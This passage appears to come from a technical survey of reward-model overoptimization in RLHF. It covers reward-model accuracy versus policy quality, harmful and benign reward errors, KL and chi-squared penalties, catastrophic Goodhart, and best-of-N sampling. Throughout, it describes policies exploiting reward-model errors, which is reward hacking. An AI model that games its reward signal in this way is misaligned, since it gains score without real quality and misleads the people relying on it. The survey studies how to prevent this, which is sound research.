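Measuring accuracy requires only pairs of responses and a label for which one is better. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization when the true reward is known. They trained ten reward models, all starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They also measured the gain in true reward from optimizing the imperfect model, divided by the gain from optimizing the true one.

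The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several samples and 0.61 when it was trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

If r̂ were the true reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, this could not happen. Accuracy would then determine what share of any increase in modelled reward is real: half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. Wen and colleagues found reward models that departed from this curve. In some of their pairs, the true reward barely fell as optimization continued, while in others with similar accuracy it fell noticeably. We would expect this if the errors depend on the response, since accuracy doesn't measure where they occur.

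Choosing test pairs by the quality of their responses improved the prediction in some cases, but sampling them from the model being optimized did not do so consistently. For PPO, accuracy predicted the result best on pairs that compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. For picking the best of several samples, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better.

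Later results range from a strong correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality to no correlation. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), accuracy on human preference data was the best of several predictors of how highly people rated the trained language models. A reward model's scores in its weaker domains predicted these ratings better than its average score did, which is consistent with policies exploiting whichever domain the reward model handles worst.

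*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. Across the eight models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.2.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality can depend heavily on the benchmark used to measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark.

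*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracies on one set of human preferences ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of just 0.37 with policy performance. A score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap" and reports that its own benchmark predicts policy quality better than others do. These high correlations come from the papers that introduced the measures, so the measures still need testing elsewhere. On present evidence, accuracy can help to reject a poor reward model but is unreliable for choosing among good ones.

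### Errors that cost nothing and errors that help

Low accuracy can also make a reward model look worse than it is. Some errors speed up learning, and others do no harm because they concern responses that the optimizer would avoid anyway. For example, if a response deserves −1 and r̂ gives it −0.5, the error will seldom matter when other responses score above zero.

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on policy-gradient training. In their simplest case, responses share no features, and each has its own adjustable number, or logit, which determines its probability relative to the others. During training,

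rate of change of y's logit = π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂ under π).

A response that scores below the policy's current average therefore becomes less probable, and its exact score makes little difference. A wrong score below the average is harmless unless it belongs to the best response. Shang and colleagues showed earlier that errors on very improbable responses are also harmless for a limited time.

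The factor π(y) also means that the logit of a common response can rise faster than that of a better but rarer one. The table below lists three responses with rewards from one of the paper's simulations and assumed starting probabilities. The last two columns show how fast each logit changes at the start, first with the true reward and then with an r̂ that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1.

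| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Change under r | Change under r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Poor | 0.69 | −1 | −0.386 | −0.014 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre response's logit grows 26 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost all the time, and the best response's probability falls to about 0.0004. By then the average reward is almost 0.8, so the best response has an advantage of only 0.2, and the policy almost never samples it. According to the equations, the best response needs about 14,000 units of time to reach a probability of one half, compared with about 35 under the wrong reward.

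Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The error helps only because policy gradient changes the policy gradually. An optimizer that compared all the responses at once would pick the best one under either reward. A mediocre response that resembles the best one may not delay learning, because the two share features.

The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even when they don't change which response scores highest. If r̂ gives 0.8 to a common but worthless response, the policy can stall at that response without gaining any true reward.

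Automatic checks can cause the same problem when they give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. Partial credit did no harm when the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start. It can be necessary when the model almost never satisfies both, because rewarding only full success gives it nothing to learn from.

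Shang and colleagues also used the classification to define harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average under r̂. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but in the main experiments the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to produce did not consistently help, so rare responses were probably not the main reason for the weak correlations.

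### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be hard to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, the variance of r̂ over the responses the current policy gives to a prompt. If r̂ gives those responses nearly the same score, the policy gradient is close to zero, even if r̂ ranks them correctly.

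They prove that the time needed for a given improvement in true reward is at least of order

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Multiplying all rewards by a constant also changes the variance, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several rewards, treating the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. This reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the fitted models, and it improved the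 policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the fitted models improved the policy more than training with the true reward did.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. High variance alone was not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised modelled reward the most, but it did not raise true reward the most because it was inaccurate.

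Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In the second experiment, the best reward model depended on the starting policy. Variance affects only the speed of learning. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

### Ranking policies with a wrong model

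Sometimes a developer only needs to choose among finished policies, such as checkpoints from several training runs. Errors that affect all the candidates equally then cancel. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive an exact formula for what remains when the scores come from a learned simulator. If the simulator's transitions are correct and only its rewards are wrong, the formula for two policies π and μ becomes

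[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = 1/(1 − γ) · [average of (r − r̂) over d^π − average of (r − r̂) over d^μ].

With learned transitions, r − r̂ gains a term for the effect of wrong next states on predicted future reward.

Suppose the simulator overestimates one policy's value by 20 and another's by 19. If we bound the two errors separately, choosing the higher-scoring policy could have a regret of up to 39. But the errors mostly cancel when we compare the policies, so the estimated difference in value is off by only 1 and the regret is at most 1. The errors don't cancel in the two-action example, because r̂ is wrong only about b.

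Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. For each robot, they ran three algorithms with three random seeds each and saved five checkpoints per run, which gave 45 policies. The learned simulator ranked about 2% of the pairs of cheetah policies and 10% of the pairs of walker policies in the wrong order.

They then used the simulator's scores to select the top policy from random pools of different sizes. Increasing the pool from 8 to 32 candidates reduced the average normalized regret for the cheetah from 0.0011 to 0.0001, but raised it for the walker from 0.047 to 0.083. A larger pool is more likely to contain a policy that the simulator badly overestimates. The pools overlapped and came from the same 45 policies, so the experiment does not establish how common this pattern is.

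Training against the simulator was riskier than ranking with it. Ariq and Ahmad gave ten policies per robot another 500 gradient steps in the frozen simulator. Average real returns fell by 22 for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, while the simulator predicted falls of only 5 and 17. Predicted and real returns both fell on average, unlike the usual pattern of rising modelled reward and falling true reward. But one cheetah policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150 while its predicted return rose from 372 to 373.

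## From 2024: penalties for moving away from the reference policy

Developers rarely maximize r̂ alone. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy π_ref, which here also generated the reward model's training data. The standard penalty is the KL divergence. Starting in 2024, theorists worked out what this penalty guarantees, showed where it fails, and proposed the χ² penalty as a replacement.

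### The policy that a KL penalty selects

With a penalty of strength β, training looks for the policy that maximizes

Ĵ(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

For a single prompt, define

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r̂(y) = β · log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r̂ turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β).

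Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_β, the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r̂/β).

In the running two-action example, b starts with a probability of 0.1% and r̂ scores it 0.1 above a. At β = 0.01, the reweighting multiplies the odds of b by e^10, or about 22,000, which gives b about 96% of the probability. The true reward falls from 0.8991 to about 0.04. At β = 0.1, the odds grow only by a factor of e, which raises b's probability to 0.27%.

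Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a version with many rare bad outputs, and use it to decide which outputs experts should label. If the bad outputs have total probability p and r̂ overrates each of them enough to put it γ above the good output, they take over half of the probability once β falls below

γ/ln((1 − p)/p).

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.0145. Making the bad outputs a thousand times rarer reduces the mean squared error a thousandfold but only halves the threshold, to 0.0072.

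### The case for the KL penalty

The KL penalty takes little compute and doesn't require counting samples or building confidence intervals for a neural network. Training already samples responses from the policy, so estimating the divergence requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to those responses.

The penalty also limits how far the policy can drift. By Pinsker's inequality, moving from π_ref to π changes the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most √(KL/2). If reward errors lie in that range, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average error by at most 0.1, however rare the badly scored responses are. But the same inequality also limits any improvement in true reward to 0.1. At a divergence of 3.2, the highest among the policies that supplied training data for the summarization experiments, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains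 either the error or the improvement.

The strongest theoretical argument concerns data. Bringing ordinary regret below ε generally takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, measured policies by their true reward minus the KL penalty instead. For this penalized regret, they proved that the number of samples grows only as 1/(βε) once ε is small. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, before factors for coverage and the size of the reward class. The derivation above explains the improvement. With r in place of r̂, it shows that the penalized regret of π̂ is exactly

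β · KL(π̂‖π*_β),

where π*_β is the best policy under the penalized true reward. Between two similar distributions, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of their difference, so halving the error in the policy cuts the penalized regret by a factor of four.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues' guarantee needs data that cover every response well enough to limit its reward error. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) added pessimism to the reward estimate, so that the data need to cover only the policy π*_β. They also proved that, on some problems, the number of samples needed must grow in proportion to that policy's coverage coefficient.

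Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found the best possible rates for penalized regret with finite lists of S prompts and A responses. Let M = S · A · C*, where C* is the largest-ratio coverage coefficient of π*_β. Apart from logarithmic factors, the penalized regret after n samples is of order M/(βn) when β is above about √(M/n), and of order √(M/n), the ordinary slow rate, when β is below it. If M = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the rate changes at about β = 0.1. The penalized regret is then of order 0.01 at β = 1 and of order 0.1 for any β below 0.1.

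The KL penalty can also work without pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain maximum-likelihood estimates are enough for the fast rate. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the optimizer can't make any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the reference policy covers every policy the optimizer could return to within that factor. But the paper's bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 10^43 at β = 0.01.

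Dandapanthula and colleagues' bound shows the same dependence for a fixed reward model. Consider the policies obtained by blending r̂ gradually into r, and let L be the largest ratio of any of them to D. Then

penalized regret ≤ L · (variance of r̂ − r over D)/(2β).

In the running example, L is 2.7 at β = 0.1, and the bound is 0.014, compared with an actual penalized regret of 0.0024. At β = 0.01, L is 957 and the bound is 48, which is too large to be informative for a reward between 0 and 1, and the actual penalized regret is 0.92.

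Low penalized regret is also a weaker result than low regret. The policy π*_β can earn less true reward than another policy π by as much as β · KL(π‖π_ref). To keep this loss below ε, β must be about ε/KL(π‖π_ref). The requirement of 1/(βε) samples then becomes KL(π‖π_ref)/ε², which loses the fast 1/ε rate.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, separates learning the whole penalized policy from learning which response is best. Kang assumes that the class of fitted reward functions is compact and contains the true reward, and that every function in it has a unique best response, ahead of the others by some minimum margin. The expected regret of r̂'s top-ranked response then shrinks exponentially, as e^(−cn). The constant c can be very small. If the only unknown is the reward of an action with probability 0.001, there is a 14% chance that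 the action never appears in a thousand comparisons, so c is at most about 0.002. The two standards can disagree in either direction. In the running example at β = 0.1, the penalized policy loses almost nothing, but r̂'s top-ranked response is b.

### A small divergence can hide a large ratio

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a response that the policy rarely gives adds little to it. Suppose the reference policy gives some response one time in a million and the new policy gives it one time in a hundred. The response is now 10,000 times as likely, and the average-ratio coverage coefficient is about 101, but the KL divergence is only 0.08.

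If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this shift can lower the average reward by at most 0.01, since it affects only one response in a hundred. The loss can be far larger if scores have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a modelled reward that is the true reward plus an error whose distribution under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, meaning that for every k > 0, the probability of an error above t exceeds e^(−kt) once t is large enough. They prove that if the modelled reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average modelled reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

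The proof raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. For example, if scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ for t of at least 1, raising the probability of scores above a million from 10^−18 to 10^−5 increases the average by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

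When the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't earn much more true reward than the reference policy does. The modelled reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A bounded reward model rules them out, although the running example shows that bounded errors can still do serious damage when β is small. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without limit.

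The error must be independent of true reward here, not just average zero at every level of it. If errors are large for mediocre responses and absent for the best ones, mediocre responses get the highest scores.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with Starling 7B, a public reward model. The scores looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The search was not exhaustive, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors of real reward models probably depend on the true reward, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even without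 heavy tails.

### Penalizing the coverage coefficient itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization and propose the χ² divergence instead:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · average over π_ref of (π/π_ref − 1)² = ½ · (C_avg(π) − 1).

This equals half the average-ratio coverage coefficient, minus one half, so the penalty increases with the same coefficient that appears in the squared-error regret bound.

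The χ²-penalized optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by

1 + (r̂(y) − λ)/β,

or by zero if this is negative, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its modelled reward instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the largest possible ratio is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

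In the running example, the two penalties give b these probabilities:

| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The two penalties can differ in strength at the same β. A KL penalty with β = 0.042 also gives b a probability of 1.1%. With only two actions, changing β lets either penalty reproduce any policy that the other selects.

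The advantage of the χ² penalty appears when the policy must both make a real improvement and avoid a bad response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless one almost all the rest of the time. The other two responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other 0. The data have about a 14% chance of containing neither, and r̂ may then confuse the two. In that case, the aim is to do about as well as the safe response.

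Let n be 10,000. A KL penalty has to be weak enough to favour the safe response over the worthless one, but the same exponential then favours the overrated response over the safe one. With this penalty, the safe response gets at least 90% of the probability only if β is between 0.071 and 0.23. With the χ² penalty, it gets at least 90% for any β from about 0.00025 to 0.31.

The same reasoning gives a regret bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square reward error and C* the average-ratio coefficient of the comparison policy. Moving from π_ref to π̂ can increase the average overestimate by at most √(C_avg(π̂) − 1) · ε, while the penalty subtracts (β/2) · (C_avg(π̂) − 1). The difference is at most ε²/(2β), whatever π̂ turns out to be. Adding the underestimate of the comparison policy and the penalty on it gives

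Regret ≤ √(C* − 1) · ε + (β/2) · (C* − 1) + ε²/(2β).

The bound does not depend on the coverage of π̂, as is also true under pessimism. Setting β = ε/√(C* − 1) reduces the bound to 2 · √(C* − 1) · ε, the same as for Lee and colleagues' pessimistic rule. In the running example at β = 0.01, the bound is 0.051 and the actual regret is 0.0099.

The best β depends on C*, which developers don't know. If β is too large, the policy stays close to the reference policy and misses improvements, but if it is too small, the last term grows. For example, if C* is 100 and ε is 0.01, the best β is about 0.001, which gives a bound of 0.2. Setting β equal to ε gives a bound of 0.6.

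Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that for penalties of this kind, coverage doesn't affect the penalized regret. In the χ² case, that regret is at most ε²/(2β). The penalty keeps both the learned policy and the penalized optimum close enough to the data that the average error over D is enough to bound the regret. But this regret again compares the learned policy only with the policy that is best after subtracting the penalty. A bound on regret in true reward against a particular policy still depends on that policy's coverage coefficient, as in the bound above.

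Huang, Zhan and colleagues build the penalty into a training method called χPO. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for the KL-penalized optimum to write the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then fits the policy directly to preference data. DPO scores a response by β · log(π/π_ref). χPO adds β · π/π_ref to that score, which is equivalent to using both penalties. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the formula requires. They also prove that χPO needs coverage of only the comparison policy if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy class contains the penalized optimum. In a more elaborate version of the four-response example, DPO fails for every β. If preferences can be cyclic, however, no algorithm can have a guarantee that needs coverage of only one policy.

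They compared the methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred each method's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods differ by less than the margin of error. The large differences occur with weak penalties and long training, and χPO's penalty is stronger at the same β, which explains part of the gap. These results support the claim that χPO is easier to tune, but not that it produces a better policy when both methods are well tuned. Huang and colleagues later applied the χ² penalty without training, by selecting among samples from the reference policy.

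### Coverage collapse and reference resets

The results above assume that training finds the penalized optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) that ordinary policy gradient can take exponentially long to reach a good policy even when the reward is exactly right.

They measure coverage by dividing one by the policy's probability of giving an optimal response, then averaging over prompts. This is the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal response. With a single prompt, it also equals the average-ratio coefficient of a policy that samples only optimal responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy.

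In their construction, the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce an optimal response. The responses share no parameters, and the gradients are exact. Even so, the optimal response can become exponentially rare as training raises the average reward, because a common, mediocre response gains probability faster. Shang and colleagues identified the same mechanism. The gradient then nearly vanishes. To bring regret below ε, the policy must pass through a state in which the optimal response takes about exp(k/√ε) samples to appear, for some constant k. Reducing ε by a factor of four doubles the exponent.

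A KL penalty of any strength fails to prevent this coverage collapse. For a regret as low as ε to be possible, β can be at most of order ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the loss of coverage is severe. If a response has become a million times rarer than under the reference policy, the penalty adds only 13.8 · β to its effective reward, or 0.14 at β = 0.01.

Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Each round then makes only a small improvement, but successive rounds can move the policy as far as needed. For policies that are linear in fixed, pretrained features, they prove that this works for variants of PPO, GRPO (a related method often used to train reasoning models) and the method used for the Kimi models. The numbers of samples and gradient steps needed depend on the starting model's coverage, not on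 the worst coverage during training.

Reference resets solve an optimization problem, and they weaken the protection against reward error. If training solves each round exactly, k rounds with strength β produce

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r̂(y)/β),

which is the optimum for a single penalty of strength β/k. In the running example, one round at β = 0.1 gives b 0.27% of the probability, but ten rounds give it 96%. Resets are therefore safest when the reward is an exact check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. With a learned reward, the number of resets matters as much as β does.

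### Good outputs that the reference policy hardly produces

As Kang points out, the KL-penalized optimum only reweights responses that the reference policy already supports. If an excellent response has a reference probability of one in a billion, it can become common under a KL penalty only if β is below about 0.05. At such a low β, an equally rare response that r̂ wrongly scores as highly becomes common too. A χ² penalty with β = 0.01 keeps the probability of each response below about one in ten million.

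Weakening the penalty would not help much in practice, because training can't reinforce a response it never samples. At the start of training, ten million samples have about a 1% chance of containing this response.

Neither penalty separates rare good responses from rare bad ones. Under both, two responses with the same reference probability and modelled reward end up equally likely, even if one is excellent and the other worthless. Separating them requires new evidence about their true rewards.

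## From 2025: picking the best of N samples with an imperfect reward model

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N, which involves no training. The developer samples N responses from the reference policy and returns the one that r̂ scores highest. Because N alone controls how strongly this method optimizes, the link between reward error, coverage and regret can be written down exactly.

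In the running two-action example, best-of-N returns b whenever b appears among the samples, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | Chance of returning b | Average true reward | √(N × mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.891 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.814 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.331 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.006 | 2.2 |

The reward error over D is 0.001 in every row, but the average modelled reward rises from 0.9001 to 0.9993, so the modelled and true rewards diverge much as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

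The last column is an upper limit on how much r̂ overestimates the policy's average reward. Best-of-N can only return a response it sampled, and the chance that a given response appears among N samples is at most N times its probability. The coverage coefficient of best-of-N is therefore at most N, and substituting N into the earlier squared-error bound gives the limit. The limit is loose for small N. At N = 10 it is 0.1, while the actual overestimate is 0.01.

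### A lower bound for a given reward model

Huang and colleagues first ask how well any selection method could do. The method receives a fixed r̂ and can sample from the reference policy as often as it likes, but it never observes the true reward. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of r̂ on the reference policy's responses to one prompt, and let C* be the average-ratio coverage coefficient of a comparison policy. They prove that for every method, and for every C* from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy allows, some problem has

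Regret ≥ ¼ · √(C* · ε²).

If C* is 100 and ε is 0.01, this is 0.025.

In the proof, r̂ gives every response a score of zero, so the method must choose a policy π̂ without any guidance from it. If π̂ stays near the reference policy, the proof compares it with a policy that moves away from the reference. If π̂ has moved far away, the proof compares it with the reference policy itself. The proof then uses a true reward that is higher on responses that the comparison policy gives more often than π̂ does, and lower on the rest, by as much as an error of ε permits. More sampling doesn't lower the resulting bound, and only a more accurate r̂ does.

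### Why best-of-N does worse than the bound allows

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N has

Regret ≤ C*/N + √(N · ε²)

once N is at least about C*. The term C*/N covers the risk that the samples contain nothing good enough to compete with the comparison policy. The other term is the overestimate from the table.

Suppose C* is 10 and ε is 0.01. At N = 100, both terms are 0.1. At N = 1,000, the search term falls to 0.01, but the overestimate can reach 0.32. In general, the terms are equal when N is (C*/ε)^(2/3), and each is then (C* · ε²)^(1/3). The regret bound therefore shrinks only with the two-thirds power of ε, so making r̂ eight times as accurate cuts it by a factor of four. A method that matched the lower bound would achieve a factor of eight.

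A sharper proof would not remove the gap, because each term corresponds to a real problem. For the search term, consider a simplified version of Huang and colleagues' construction, in which the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The reference policy gives a response numbered above k with probability 4^−k, and the comparison policy does so with probability 2^−k, for every k up to 20. The average-ratio coefficient is then less than 8, although the largest ratio is about a million. Suppose that only responses above k have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, where 2^k = 2N. The comparison policy's expected reward is then 1/(2N). N samples from the reference policy contain a rewarded response with probability at most N/4^k = 1/(4N), so even a perfect r̂ leaves a regret of at least 1/(4N).

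The overestimation problem resembles the running example. If a response has probability 1/N and r̂ overrates it by √N · ε, it adds only ε² to the mean squared error. Best-of-N samples it at least 63% of the time and can then lose about √N · ε. A developer who knows C* and ε, but not which problem they face, can't pick an N that is safe for both, because a small N does badly on the numbered responses and a large N does badly on the overrated one.

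The gap closes under uniform coverage, meaning the comparison policy's largest ratio, C_max, is also moderate. The search term then becomes e^(−N/C_max), which falls much faster than C*/N. An N of order C_max · log(1/ε) is enough to bring regret to order √(C_max · ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor.

Tasks with right and wrong answers are like this. If 1% of the reference policy's answers are correct, C* and C_max are both 100, as in the earlier example of excellent responses. With ε = 0.001, drawing about 690 samples leaves a 0.1% chance that none is correct, and r̂ can overestimate the average reward by at most 0.026.

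### The pessimistic sampler

In best-of-N, N determines both how widely the method searches and how far its output can stray from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these. It uses N for the search and a χ² penalty of strength β to limit the straying. Without any training, it approximately samples from the χ²-penalized policy:

1. Draw N responses and score them with r̂.
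2. Give each response the weight w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), and choose the threshold λ that makes the N weights average one. Sorting the scores and going through them once is enough to find λ.
3. Calculate M = (1 − λ)/β, the weight of a response with the highest possible score.
4. Go through N new draws, accept each with probability w/M, and return the first one accepted. If there is none, return one further draw from the reference policy.

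The last step is rejection sampling. The chance of drawing a response and then accepting it is proportional to its reference probability times w, as is its probability under the penalized policy. Because the weights average one, the sampler accepts about one draw in M.

In the running example with β = 0.01, λ is about 0.89 and M is about 11. The sampler accepts *b* every time but *a* only 9% of the time, which reproduces *b*'s 1.1% share from the previous section. This share is about the same whether N is 5,000 or 5 million, whereas best-of-N returns *b* 99% of the time at N = 5,000.

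The previous section's regret bound for the χ² penalty still holds, up to constants, once N is of order 1/β, ignoring logarithms. With the best β, regret is of order √(C* · ε²), which matches the lower bound. If C* is 10 and ε is 0.01, this takes N of order 300, compared with 100 for best-of-N with the best choice of N. Huang and colleagues prove that some extra sampling is unavoidable, since any method with regret this low needs at least about 1/ε samples on some problems. Rejection sampling from a KL-penalized policy can take of order e^(1/β) samples, which is impractical when β is small.

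Additional samples don't break the guarantee, because β determines which policy is imitated and more samples only make the imitation more exact. Performance can still decline as N grows if a small N happened to beat the guarantee, but it can't fall below the guaranteed level.

### Growing N on real tasks

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods at N = 8,192 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with drawing a single sample.

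| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the weakest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. With ArmoRM, best-of-N came out ahead on both tasks. The differences on MMLU were small compared with the margins of error.

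The comparison favours the pessimistic sampler because the researchers tuned β but kept N fixed. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is also tuned. This agrees with their theory, since the largest and average ratios are equal when answers are either right or wrong. A clearer test would need graded rewards, such as the quality of a proof. Their small trial on open-ended chat questions was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

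Huang and colleagues also plotted ArmoRM's scores for answers to one GSM8K question. Some correct answers scored higher than every wrong one, so the top-scoring sample would always be correct once N was large enough. The pessimistic sampler loses accuracy in such cases because it guards against overestimates that aren't there.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the amount of caution for each prompt by estimating how densely the scores cluster near the maximum. It uses weights close to those of the χ² penalty when many responses score near the top, and moves toward the exponential weights of the KL penalty when high scores are rare. In tests with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while the χ² sampler levelled off early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak than the χ² sampler and avoided best-of-N's later decline.

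Hsu and colleagues justify the rule by comparing upper bounds on regret, and these bounds may not rank the methods correctly. Their formula for the χ² weights, 1 + r̂/β, also omits the threshold λ. Without λ, a response that scores 1 never gets more than twice the weight of one that scores 0.5, however small β is. This could explain part of the early levelling-off.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

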